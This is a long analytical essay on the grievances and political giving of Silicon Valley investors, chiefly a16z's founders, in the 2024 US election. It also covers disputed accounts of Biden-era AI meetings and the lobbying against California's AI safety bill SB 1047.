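"Debanking" is when a bank closes or refuses to open an account because it considers the customer too risky. Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan in November 2024 that this had happened to about 30 technology founders in four years, with no written rule and no appeal. The Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*, a sympathetic opinion column, reports his claim that the administration used debanking mainly against political enemies and then against start-ups it disliked. In January 2025 he broadened the claim, telling Douthat that "an entire generation of founders" had been debanked.

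The best evidence that regulators privately pressured banks over crypto came out after the election. Following a lawsuit backed by Coinbase, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, released letters in which its staff had asked about two dozen banks to pause crypto business or hold off starting it. But the letters mostly concerned products that banks wanted to offer, such as bitcoin trading, and nothing in them supports the claim about political enemies. In public, regulators had said in January 2023 that they neither prohibited nor discouraged banks from serving any lawful type of customer. But they also warned at length about crypto in the same statement, and a cautious banker could easily have taken that as discouragement.

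Banks also have their own reasons to drop a customer. They face large penalties for handling criminals' money, and if they report a customer's transactions as suspicious, the law forbids them to tell the customer. A founder who gets no explanation may suspect politics, and outsiders can't easily check whether that was the reason.

The administration had also helped start-ups greatly. In March 2023, venture capital firms advised companies to withdraw their money from Silicon Valley Bank, where thousands of start-ups kept their cash. This advice helped start the run that destroyed the bank. Regulators then guaranteed every deposit, although most of the money was above the $250,000 insurance limit.

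### Mergers

Selling a start-up to a larger company can be very profitable for its investors. a16z put $250,000 into Instagram in 2010 and received $78 million, more than 300 times its investment, when Facebook bought it two years later. Few technology companies listed on a stock exchange in 2022 or 2023, after interest rates rose. That made acquisitions more valuable to investors while Khan was trying to stop some of them.

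Andreessen and Horowitz accused regulators of "punitively blocking" the sale of startups to big companies. FTC Chair Lina Khan believed that dominant companies buy young rivals before those rivals can threaten them. Both sides often cite Facebook's purchase of Instagram as an example. The FTC sued Facebook over that purchase in December 2020, while Trump was still president, and lost in November 2025. Under Khan, it also sued to stop Meta from buying Within, a maker of virtual-reality fitness apps, and lost in 2023.

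Federal agencies opened in-depth investigations into only about 2% of the deals reported to them in those years, and companies didn't have to report most small deals. But that figure doesn't include deals that were never proposed, and a big company may not make an offer if it expects a year in court.

The design software company Figma, another a16z investment, shows how hard it is to tell whether blocking a sale hurts investors. Adobe agreed to buy it for $20 billion in 2022 but dropped the deal in December 2023, mainly because of objections from European and British regulators. Figma went public in July 2025 and ended its first day of trading worth about three times Adobe's price, which Khan presented as a vindication. The shares lost most of that gain within months.

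Khan is a counterexample to the claim that the government worked against every start-up. Some people at Y Combinator liked her hostility to the largest tech companies, and so did JD Vance, a former venture capitalist. In July 2024 she told an audience at Y Combinator that open-weight AI models could free start-ups from dependence on a few large companies, a view a16z shared.

### The 25% minimum tax

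When Andreessen explained his endorsement of Trump in July 2024, he called a tax proposal "the final straw". Americans normally pay tax on an investment gain only when they sell, and if they die first, their heirs can usually sell at once without owing tax on that gain. *General Explanations of the Administration's Fiscal Year 2025 Revenue Proposals* (U.S. Treasury Department, 2024) proposed a minimum income tax on people with wealth above $100 million, whom it described as the richest 0.01% of taxpayers. The tax would count unrealised gains as income, and the full 25% rate would apply to people with wealth above $200 million.

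Andreessen argued that "venture capital just ends" under the tax, because founders are rich only on paper. If an investor buys a few shares at a high price, the founder's whole stake goes up in value, but she gets no cash. She would have to keep selling pieces of her company to pay the tax, so she'd be better off with a job at Google.

Suppose a founder got her shares for almost nothing, and in one year they rise in value by $400 million, from close to zero. She has no other wealth or income. Under the ordinary version of the proposal:

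1. Her minimum tax is 25% of $400 million, which is $100 million.
2. She can pay this first bill in nine equal yearly instalments of about $11.1 million. For bills from later years she'd get five instalments.
3. The payments count towards the tax she'll owe when she sells. If she sells at the same price, that tax is $95.2 million at the existing top rate of 23.8%, so the minimum tax has already covered it.

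Treasury had included an option for people who own only private shares and would still struggle to find $11.1 million a year. A taxpayer can leave her private shares out of the calculation if easily traded assets, such as listed shares, make up less than 20% of her wealth. She then pays nothing on them until she sells, when she owes the normal tax plus a deferral charge of up to 10% of the gain.

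| | Tax due while she holds the shares | Total tax after she sells at the same price |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law | None | $95.2 million |
| Minimum tax, ordinary version | About $11.1 million a year for nine years | $95–100 million |
| Minimum tax, option for illiquid wealth | None | Up to $135.2 million |

So this founder wouldn't have to sell any of her company early. She might pay $40 million more in the end, but she would still keep about $265 million. The tax wouldn't have ended venture capital either, because Treasury aimed it at rich individuals and most of the industry's money comes from institutions.

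Other parts of Andreessen's objection remain valid. A wealthy investor who holds many listed shares couldn't use the option, and might put less into start-ups. The valuation rules also look bad for founders. Treasury planned to start with the price from the latest funding round and assume that the shares kept rising at the five-year government bond rate plus two percentage points until the next valuation. If a company was failing between rounds, its founder could owe tax on wealth that no longer existed, unless she won an appeal. She could get refunds later, but too late to help pay that year's bill.

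Andreessen also predicted that the $100 million threshold would come down over time. There is a precedent in the minimum tax that Congress created in 1969 after learning that 155 high earners had paid no income tax. By the 2010s, its successor applied to several million households.

Another tax increase in the same document might have cost successful founders and investors more. Treasury wanted to tax capital gains at ordinary income rates for people with incomes above $1 million. With related changes, this would have raised the top rate to 44.6%, or $178.4 million on a $400 million gain. The change would also have removed most of the tax advantage of carried interest for partners at large venture firms.

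The proposals had little chance of becoming law. Alston & Bird's *Green Book Previews Biden's 2025 Tax Reform Debate* (2024) noted that nobody expected the Republican House to act on them. Democrats controlled both houses of Congress when Biden first suggested the minimum tax, and they didn't pass it.

### Access

On the podcast where they endorsed Trump, Horowitz said the two founders had met White House chief of staff Jeff Zients, national security adviser Jake Sullivan and commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, but had "attempted and failed" to meet Biden. Horowitz had also asked Gensler for a meeting at least half a dozen times, and had tried to reach him through a former office mate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

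These quotations come from Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), in which Mike Masnick argues that the investors' real grievance was access and that policy was a pretext. He contrasts their irritation with their delight at a three-hour dinner with Trump. Calling policy a pretext probably goes too far, because a firm with so much money in crypto had good reason to care about crypto policy regardless of its access. But a16z had better access to the Biden administration than almost any company its size, and few investors can expect to see the president.

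The founders had some grounds for feeling that the administration put the largest AI companies first. In May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, and Biden dropped by, according to the White House's *Readout of White House Meeting with CEOs on Advancing Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The White House had an obvious reason to invite them, since it wanted to discuss the risks of the most advanced models, which these companies were building. But an investor who already suspected a cartel could see the meeting as evidence of one.

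### What did officials say about AI in 2024?

Andreessen's most serious accusation is that officials at White House meetings told him and Horowitz that the government would allow only a few large AI companies and would control them directly. He dates the meetings to the spring of 2024, and in one telling to May. The two men have told the story at least four times, and their account has changed.

| When and where | What officials reportedly said about start-ups | Prediction or threat? |
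|---|---|---|
| July 2024, a16z's podcast (Horowitz) | Start-ups won't be important, and only a few companies will be able to field big models | Prediction |
| November 2024, Joe Rogan | Don't start them, because they can't succeed and "there's no way that we're going to permit that" | Both |
| December 2024, Bari Weiss | Don't fund them, because they are "not going to be allowed to exist" | Advice and threat |
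| January 2025, Ross Douthat | "There will be no start-ups", and the days of freely releasing code online "are over" | Threat |

Horowitz gave the earliest and mildest account, within months of the meetings. He complained that officials "think they know a lot" about which companies would matter and didn't understand how AI was developing, which is a complaint about bad forecasting. On the same podcast, Andreessen said that Biden's executive order would create "an OPEC of AI", after the cartel of oil-exporting countries, and wondered whether the reason was "ignorance" or "malevolence". He may have been asking for effect, but if officials had told him flatly a few weeks earlier that they would permit only two or three companies, he would have known the answer.

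Andreessen's account included one alarming detail from the start, though. In July 2024 he quoted an official as saying that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and could do the same to any area of mathematics it thought was "leading in a bad direction". He said the quotation was word for word, and he repeated it to Douthat six months later in nearly the same form. The remark can't have been a forecast about market share. If an official said this, even loosely, an investor in AI start-ups had good reason to worry.

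Keeping AI research secret would have been very difficult. Congress passed a special law to keep nuclear weapons research secret, and that research depended on scarce materials and government laboratories. By contrast, thousands of people around the world already knew how to build AI models, and a US appeals court had ruled in 2000 that the Constitution protects source code as speech.

Andreessen's listeners couldn't check any of this. TechCrunch (2024) pointed out after the Weiss interview that nobody knew whom he had met or how the others would remember it. Horowitz had named three senior officials on the July podcast but didn't say which of them, if any, had made these remarks.

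Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, gave the most direct reply. In The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), Klein played him a recording of Andreessen's account and asked whether he had been part of that conversation. Buchanan said he had met Andreessen once and that Andreessen had raised concerns about start-ups and competition. He pointed to the administration's record, including the executive order's section on competition and instructions to federal agencies to buy AI from a wide range of suppliers, but didn't say outright that the account was false. He also denied that the large AI companies had asked for the order's reporting rule. He said they hadn't known it was coming and that some of their chief executives estimated compliance at one day of work for one employee.

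Buchanan's next remarks make the milder reading more likely. He thought the economics of AI would "force things towards big companies", and that the administration had been pushing against this. The cost of training the best models was doubling or tripling every year. An official who believed this might well tell a venture capitalist that funding a rival to OpenAI was a waste of money. If the official added that the government would have to regulate the few companies left, the venture capitalist could take this as a plan to get rid of all the others.

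Klein suggested a related explanation. Some people in AI safety think the government will eventually have to control the most powerful models, and that it can't do this if anyone can download the weights. Klein had heard that view from safety advocates but not necessarily from the administration. Two months after the May meeting, the Commerce Department recommended leaving open weights unrestricted for now. That is hard to reconcile with a settled decision to end the release of code, though it doesn't rule out one official wanting such a policy.

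Sam Altman also contradicted Andreessen. When Weiss asked him about the accusation on her podcast, he said he had been in meetings with the administration and other companies and had never heard anything like it, according to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen's description of AI meetings with Biden administration*. He also denied wanting rules that would hold back small competitors, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. Altman had a motive to deny the plan, since OpenAI would have been one of the two or three survivors. But Trump had just won and Altman was trying to get on good terms with him, so contradicting one of Trump's advisers did him no obvious good. However, he wasn't describing the meeting Andreessen attended, and officials may have spoken differently to different visitors.

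MRC Free Speech America's *Trump AI Czar Sacks Blasts Biden Ties* (2026) reported that Sacks revived the accusation on social media on 1 March 2026. He linked the former Biden officials to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Trump administration over military use of its models. Anthropic had hired two of Biden's AI staff, Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra, and taken on Buchanan as an adviser. The LessWrong post *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode*, which cites the news site Semafor for these appointments, adds that the company also employs Republican-aligned policy staff. The jobs give critics a reason to ask whose side these officials were on, but the officials took them after the meetings, so they aren't evidence of what anyone said there.

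The most likely explanation is that officials predicted a few giant companies would dominate the market and talked about regulating them closely, and that at least one official boasted about what the government could do to dangerous research. In later accounts, Andreessen described the prediction as a decision. The prediction alone still gave him reason to be alarmed, because officials who expect only three companies to matter will write rules with those three in mind, and may not notice or much care how the rules affect other companies.

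## Which investors backed Trump in 2024, and which did not?

Reid Hoffman, like Andreessen and Horowitz, wanted Lina Khan out of the Federal Trade Commission, but he gave $7 million to help elect Kamala Harris. So the investors' grievances alone can't explain who supported Trump. Many of the investors who backed him had previously voted for Democrats or condemned him.

### What technology founders believed in 2017

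The best evidence about the industry's earlier views is a survey from February 2017, a month after Trump first took office. In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) randomly sampled founders and chief executives from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies, and invited 4,245 of them to take part. They received 691 replies (16%) and analysed the 603 from American citizens or residents. They also surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public. The *American Journal of Political Science* published the results in 2019.

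About 75% of the founders had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and 9% had supported Trump. They were as liberal as Democratic donors on social issues, and 56% wanted more immigration. They also wanted to tax the rich, with 83% in favour of higher taxes on people earning over $1 million a year. But 82% thought it was too hard to fire workers, 74% wanted labour unions to lose influence, and 70% opposed regulating Uber as strictly as taxis. When the researchers asked people to choose between four combinations of policies, the founders' favourite was unusual:

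| Preferred combination | Founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate business tightly and tax the wealthy for social programmes | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% |
| Tax the wealthy, but don't regulate tightly | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% |
| Regulate tightly, but don't tax the wealthy | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Do neither | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% |

The founders might have opposed regulation only because it would cost them money, so the researchers ran experiments to find out. They asked half the founders whether it was fair for Uber to charge more when demand was high, and 93% said it was. They asked the other half about florists raising prices on a holiday, and 96% said that was fair, although most of the public disagreed. In a second experiment, they asked some people whether regulating business did more harm than good, and asked others about regulating a particular industry.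 Founders were more hostile to regulating technology than to regulating banks, by 0.78 points on a four-point scale, but the gap among Democratic donors was also 0.78 points.

The researchers also found that 57% of computer science students at Stanford chose the founders' favourite combination, compared with 39% of biology students. Most of the computer science students had no company to protect yet, so the founders' dislike of regulation looks at least partly sincere.

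This dislike of regulation was already widespread when fewer than one founder in ten supported Trump. Those who later switched to him probably changed their minds about how much regulation mattered, or what to expect from Democrats, rather than about regulation itself. The survey can't prove this, because the researchers questioned founders, not investors, and only once. They asked about drones and self-driving cars but not about catastrophic risks from AI. Andreessen also doesn't fit the pattern very well, because he called a tax on the very rich the final straw, whereas most founders in 2017 wanted the rich to pay more (though the researchers didn't ask about taxing unrealised gains).

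### From a pledge to an endorsement

a16z began funding candidates as a firm only after Biden signed his AI order. On 14 December 2023, six weeks after the signing, Horowitz (2023), in *Politics and the Future*, described the firm as "non-partisan, one issue voters". It would support candidates who were optimistic about technology and oppose those who wanted to "choke off important technologies". He thought AI should obey the law, but that governments shouldn't regulate "math, FLOPs, methods of R&D". FLOPs are the computing operations that Biden's thresholds counted. Horowitz didn't reject all regulation, because he praised the internet rules of the 1990s and asked for clear rules on crypto.

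Trump had promised in Iowa earlier that month to cancel Biden's AI order on his first day in office. The investors didn't have to persuade him, and a16z's one-issue test favoured him from the start, at least on AI.

Sacks and Palihapitiya held a fundraiser for Trump at Sacks's San Francisco house on 6 June 2024. About 80 people attended, paying up to $300,000 each or $500,000 a couple, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, more support for Trump is trickling in* (2024). Harmeet Dhillon, a lawyer who spoke for the campaign, said the event raised $12 million. The guests included Coinbase executives, some AI executives and JD Vance, then a senator from Ohio. Trump talked for about an hour on many subjects, including AI and crypto.

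Neither host had supported Trump for long. Sacks had supported Clinton in 2016 (Mathews, 2024, *Silicon Valley is at war with itself over Kamala Harris vs. Trump*), and after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 he said Trump had disqualified himself from national office. Palihapitiya had given money to Democrats. Before they settled on Trump, the two had also hosted fundraisers for Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and for Vivek Ramaswamy, one of Trump's Republican rivals. They seem to have wanted an alternative to Biden before they wanted Trump in particular.

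In early July the Republican Party published a platform that promised to repeal Biden's AI order and end what it called a crackdown on crypto. On 15 July Trump chose Vance as his running mate. Vance had worked for one of Thiel's investment firms and then co-founded his own, Narya Capital, with money from Thiel and Andreessen, among others. Thiel also put about $15 million into Vance's 2022 Senate race. Investors could expect Vance to understand their business, but he had praised Khan, so he might not share their views on mergers.

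Andreessen and Horowitz had dinner with Trump that summer at Bedminster, his golf club in New Jersey. Most of what is public about the conversation comes from the two of them. According to Horowitz, Trump found AI scary but thought America had to win, because otherwise China would. Andreessen had made a similar argument in 2023, but without calling AI scary.

Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump on their podcast on 16 July. They warned that a second Biden term could crush start-ups and send the United States into a decline like Argentina's (Fortune, 2024). Eleven days earlier, they had written that their firm stayed out of political fights that didn't directly concern start-ups. But a president also decides on immigration, abortion and war, so anyone who endorses a candidate because of start-up policy also helps bring about the candidate's other policies.

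Several founders objected for this reason. Merci Grace, a former venture capitalist and former head of growth at the software company Slack, wrote that she felt betrayed "that they'd trade us away for more money". But Anu Duggal, who runs a fund for female founders, told Mathews that the subject hardly came up at a two-day event she opened for more than 100 of them the day after the podcast. Whether or not a16z lost deals over the endorsement, its fundraising didn't suffer noticeably. Horowitz announced in 2026 that the firm had raised $15 billion.

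Other firms tried to stay out of the election. Roelof Botha, who ran Sequoia Capital, one of a16z's main rivals, said his partnership took no political point of view. Its partners could do as they liked, and one of them, Shaun Maguire, announced a $300,000 donation to Trump. He told Mathews that he had "lost lots of friends". Maguire had supported Clinton in 2016 and given to nobody in 2020, according to Pirate Wires, a technology publication. Even at a16z, one partner, John O'Farrell, pledged to support Harris, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2024).

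### The investors who backed Harris

Biden withdrew on 21 July 2024, five days after a16z's founders endorsed Trump. Some Democratic donors had already stopped giving, for reasons that had little to do with technology. Bradley Tusk, a venture capitalist who gave Biden a six-figure sum in 2020, hadn't planned to give in 2024 because he didn't think the money could help Biden win. When Harris replaced Biden, Tusk pledged six figures again, according to Michigan Public's *Tech luminaries and VCs go all-in on Kamala Harris campaign* (2024). Andrew Byrnes, a fundraiser, raised twice as much for Harris in a week as he had for Biden in a year. So some of the apparent turn against Democrats in early July was probably a loss of confidence in Biden.

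Leslie Feinzaig, who runs a small venture fund, was annoyed by the attention Trump's supporters were getting, so she wrote a short pledge for Harris under the name "VCs for Kamala". She collected 100 signatures in the five days before publishing it on 31 July, according to VCs for Kamala. Axios' *More than 200 venture capitalists pledge support to Kamala Harris* (2024) counted more than 200 signatories that day, including Hoffman, Khosla, Conway and the entrepreneur Mark Cuban. The total eventually passed 800.

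The group claimed that its signatories represented more than $300 billion in assets. That appears to be far more than a16z had, but most of the money belonged to the signatories' funds. They pledged only their own votes, and signing required no payment. The pledge is good evidence that many venture capitalists opposed Trump, but much weaker evidence of their views on AI safety regulation.

The group described itself as "pro-business, pro-American dream, pro-entrepreneurship, and pro-technological progress", a description a16z could have used for itself. Tusk shared one of the Trump supporters' main economic complaints. He told Mathews that investors could easily sell their stakes under Trump and couldn't under Biden, though he didn't think either president necessarily deserved the credit or blame. But he told NPR that the industry supported Harris simply because it didn't want Trump to be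 president.

Hoffman agreed with a16z about Khan, and after his $7 million gift he said on CNN that Harris should replace her. He sat on the board of Microsoft, which the FTC was investigating. A coalition of consumer groups, labour unions and others asked Harris to support Khan, and Hoffman said his donation came without conditions. Days before a gunman shot Trump in July, Hoffman had also said he wished Trump were an "actual martyr". He later said the remark was taken out of context and condemned violence.

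Khosla and Andreessen had a real disagreement about AI, and they also disagreed about Trump. Khosla hosted a fundraiser for Biden in May 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). The two had quarrelled about AI that March, when Khosla compared publishing the most powerful models to publishing the Manhattan Project and Andreessen accused him of lobbying to ban open-source AI. Khosla had a large stake in OpenAI, which kept its best models private, while Andreessen's firm, a16z, had invested in companies that published theirs.

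AI regulation did not decide every investor's choice of candidate. Conway called on technology companies to unite behind Harris and "save our democracy", but by 2025 he supported Leading the Future alongside Lonsdale, a Trump donor, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Harris had spoken in favour of regulating AI in London on the eve of the Bletchley Park summit, and warned that without oversight some companies would put profit ahead of public safety. Conway apparently considered Trump a bigger problem than her support for regulation.

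In October 2024, Horowitz told a16z's staff that he and his wife, Felicia, would give a significant amount to groups supporting Harris, a friend they had known for more than ten years. He had discussed technology policy with her team and was hopeful, but the firm kept its position because she hadn't announced her policies. His decision doesn't seem to have been based on a single issue, but it suggests he didn't think a Harris victory would be the end of American start-ups, whatever he had feared from Biden in July.

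### How much of the industry moved?

The table shows what the best-known investors did in 2024. The figures are incomplete because people can give to many committees and some groups don't disclose their donors.

| Investor | Candidate | Public support and known money |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen, a16z | Trump | Endorsed him; with Horowitz, gave $7 million to Right for America, a pro-Trump group |
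| Ben Horowitz, a16z | Trump, later also Harris | Endorsed Trump in July; promised money to support Harris in October |
| David Sacks, Craft Ventures | Trump | Hosted the $12 million fundraiser and spoke at the Republican convention |
| Chamath Palihapitiya, Social Capital | Trump | Co-hosted the fundraiser |
| Joe Lonsdale, 8VC | Trump | Gave $1 million to America PAC, Elon Musk's pro-Trump super PAC |
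| Shaun Maguire, Sequoia | Trump | Announced $300,000 |
| Peter Thiel, Founders Fund | Trump, reluctantly | Spoke for him at the 2016 convention, but said he would give nothing in 2024 |
| Reid Hoffman, Greylock | Biden, then Harris | Gave $7 million to support Harris |
| Vinod Khosla, Khosla Ventures | Biden, then Harris | Hosted a fundraiser for Biden and signed the pledge for Harris |
| Ron Conway, SV Angel | Harris | Endorsed her and signed the pledge |

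Hoffman's single gift was as large as the a16z founders' combined gift to Right for America. Andreessen and Horowitz gave ten times as much, $70 million, to crypto super PACs, according to the Brennan Center. Most of that went to Fairshake, which supports or opposes candidates of either party based on their views on crypto. A Bloomberg story in Fortune (2024), based on Federal Election Commission records, already put a16z's gifts to Fairshake at $44 million by mid-July and ranked both founders among the ten biggest donors of the election. Counting all of this money as support for Trump would badly overstate what they gave him. Their giving also suggests that crypto mattered more to them in 2024 than either Trump or AI.

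For the industry as a whole, the totals lean heavily towards Democrats:

- In the 2020 campaign, employees of six of the largest technology companies gave Biden nearly 20 times as much as they gave Trump.
- By May 2024, people in the communications and electronics sector, which includes technology companies, had given $18.1 million to Biden and groups supporting him, and $1.4 million to Trump's side, a ratio of about 13 to 1. These numbers come from OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, and appeared in the Los Angeles Times' report on the fundraiser.
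- By June 2024, venture capitalists had given more than four times as much to Democrats as to Republicans. The Information took this from a count by Pirate Wires, whose editor works at Thiel's Founders Fund and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the Democrats' lead.
- Over the whole 2024 election cycle, about 80% of the sector's donations went to Democrats, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Political Wire (2025).

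These counts cover different people and periods, so they can't be used to detect a shift of a few percentage points. A drop from 20-to-1 to 13-to-1 might be real, or it might only reflect the difference between large companies' employees and the whole sector. But a mass defection would have shown up in the counts, and none did. The Los Angeles Times also found that only about 3% of Silicon Valley donors who had given to the Democratic nominee in 2016 or 2020 gave to Trump in the next election.

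Sacks discounted this kind of evidence because he thought there was a lot of "preference falsification" in Silicon Valley, meaning that people supported Trump privately but were afraid to admit it. This is plausible for donations, because the government publishes donors' names. But voting is secret, so hidden supporters should show up in the election results. In Santa Clara County, which covers much of Silicon Valley, Trump's share of the vote rose from 25.2% in 2020 to about 28% in 2024, roughly the same increase as he had nationally. Fortune (2025) reports that almost seven in ten Silicon Valley voters chose someone else. Most of those voters aren't investors, so Sacks could still have been right about his own circle, but there can't have been very many secret supporters in the wider population.

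Among the 100 wealthiest Americans, by contrast, many technology billionaires had moved towards the Republicans, according to a *Washington Post* study of political giving described by FlowingData (2025). Musk alone spent more than $250 million to help Trump, over 30 times what Andreessen and Horowitz gave to Right for America. The technology industry's total spending for Trump therefore depends heavily on whether it includes Musk's, since his main businesses make cars and rockets.

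The New York Review of Books concluded during the campaign that Trumpism was still "a minority tendency within the tech patriciate", though it conceded that right-wing ideas had found a wider audience there under Biden. Donations and votes show that the investors who supported Trump were a small part of the industry, but a few people with nine- or ten-figure fortunes can fund a campaign without their colleagues' support. Trump's supporters also got much more attention than the hundreds of investors who voted for the Democrat, as most of them had in 2016.

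### The group chats

The minority of investors who moved toward Trump had been talking in private for years. For *The group chats that changed America*, Smith (2025), the editor of the news site Semafor, interviewed about 20 members of WhatsApp and Signal group chats, many of which revolved around Andreessen. Smith considered these chats the single most important place where the alliance between Silicon Valley and Trump took shape.

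In spring 2020, Sriram Krishnan, who later became a partner at a16z, started a WhatsApp group called "Build" with a dozen prominent technology figures. Within a year he had created dozens more groups, including some about AI. These early groups weren't about Trump, and when politics came up, executives mostly complained about their employees' political demands and discussed how to defeat San Francisco's progressive district attorney.

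Later that year Andreessen joined a Signal group with Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist, and several writers who had signed an open letter defending free debate. In July 2021 some of the writers publicly criticised new state laws against teaching "critical race theory", an academic approach to racism that conservatives wanted out of schools. Andreessen was furious with one of them, and the group broke up. Rufo told Smith that he had treated the chats as a way to "radicalize tech elites", whom he saw as the right's most promising new allies.

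In May 2022 Andreessen asked the political writer Richard Hanania to "make me a chat of smart right-wing people". Hanania did, but he left a year later. He had argued with the others about Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election, and felt they didn't want to listen. He thought Andreessen had become more radical, though a friend of Andreessen's told Smith that it was Hanania who had changed.

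All of this began well before Biden's AI order, and much of it before ChatGPT, so AI regulation can't have started Andreessen's move to the right. It's less clear how much the chats influenced him. Somebody who asks for a chat of right-wing people already partly agrees with them. Most of the messages had been automatically deleted, so Smith had to rely on people's memories, and Rufo had a reason to exaggerate his own influence.

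Still, the chats are a reason to be careful about counting how many investors shared a view. Thomas Chatterton Williams, a writer in the group that broke up, told Smith that outsiders would think "everyone was arriving at conclusions independently", when in fact a small group of people were talking to each other. If ten investors who have been in the same chat say in the same month that Biden is destroying start-ups, their statements aren't ten independent pieces of evidence.

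The agreement didn't last long after the election. In summer 2024 the entrepreneur Erik Torenberg had started a Signal group called "Chatham House", which grew to about 300 members and included Democrats such as Cuban. When Trump announced sweeping tariffs in April 2025 and share prices fell, some investors in the group turned against his economic policy. Sacks complained that the group had become "worthless" because its loudest members suffered from "Trump Derangement Syndrome". He told Torenberg to start a new one "with just smart people", and Maguire soon left the group.

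## How was California's SB 1047 defeated, and were the claims against it true?

SB 1047 would have required the developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers and take reasonable care to prevent disasters. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024, and both houses of California's legislature passed it by large majorities in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. a16z and Y Combinator were its loudest opponents, and some of what they told start-up founders about the bill was false.

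### What the final bill required

The bill applied to a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's executive order, and more than $100 million of computing power at average cloud prices. Wiener said in July that no publicly released model had used that much computation.

There was a separate rule for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of the result. From 2027 a state agency could change the numbers of operations, but the dollar amounts would only rise with inflation. According to California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text that went to Newsom, the developer of a covered model had to:

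- protect the model against theft, and be able to shut down every copy it controlled;
- write a safety and security protocol before training began, saying how it would test the model and when it would shut it down, and publish a version without the secrets;
- test the model before release, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026;
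- report safety incidents, such as the theft of the weights, to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

All of this was meant to prevent "critical harm". The main examples were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The definition also included equally severe damage by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same act by a person would be a serious enough crime. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The legislators never said how many deaths counted as "mass casualties".

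The bill did not require developers to get a permit, but it barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Developers would judge this themselves, and a court might later disagree.

The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $150 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would be $15 million and $45 million. These penalties applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

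The bill would have barred developers from preventing employees from reporting dangers to the attorney general or the labour commissioner, or punishing them for doing so. This protection would also have covered contractors, as well as warnings about models below the bill's thresholds.

### How the bill changed

Legislators amended the bill ten times between March and August, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. Some claims about the bill were therefore true in one month and false in another. The original text is in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained the June changes in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

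| | 7 February | 20 June | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Same as June |
| Fine-tuned models | Exempt | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonably exclude" dangerous capabilities, or adopt safeguards | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
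| Lying to the state | Perjury, a crime | Perjury | Civil penalties |
| Shutdown | All copies held by "a person" | Any covered model, plus the modified copies its developer controls | Only copies the developer controls |
| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | Required from 2028 | Required from 2026 |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | The division, under a five-member board | A nine-member board and no division |

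Some of the critics' complaints led to clear improvements. Early versions of the bill excused developers from most duties if they could vouch for a model's safety before training it. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that developers can't test a model before it is trained, and the committee removed the exemption.

Most of the August changes weakened the bill. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked for the amendment limiting the penalties that could be imposed before any harm had occurred. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) called this the most significant amendment and said it greatly weakened the bill's protections. Brookings also described it as a bar on suing before harm was imminent, but the text limits only the penalties, so the attorney general could apparently still have asked a court for an injunction.

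Whistle-blower protection got stronger. The Markup (2024) reported that in June a committee recommended expanding it, soon after current and former OpenAI and Google employees published a letter asking for a right to warn the public about dangers.

### The campaign

In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), an interview a16z published on 19 June, its partner Anjney Midha said start-ups and investors felt "blindsided". He called the bill "blatant regulatory capture" and wanted "zero liability at the model layer", meaning that only people who misuse a model should be liable. He also told listeners to call their Assembly members and complain on Twitter. The newsletter From the New World, which also opposed the bill, noted that a16z had put up a website against it. a16z also hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist and close friend of Newsom.

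Y Combinator wrote an open letter that roughly 140 start-ups signed, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*. Wiener answered both firms on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). He said he had published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and that Y Combinator was among the first groups he had asked for comments. Neither firm had sent him a detailed proposal for improving it. Y Combinator had at least nine months' notice, though founders may well have felt blindsided. Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he hadn't appreciated "how toxic the division is".

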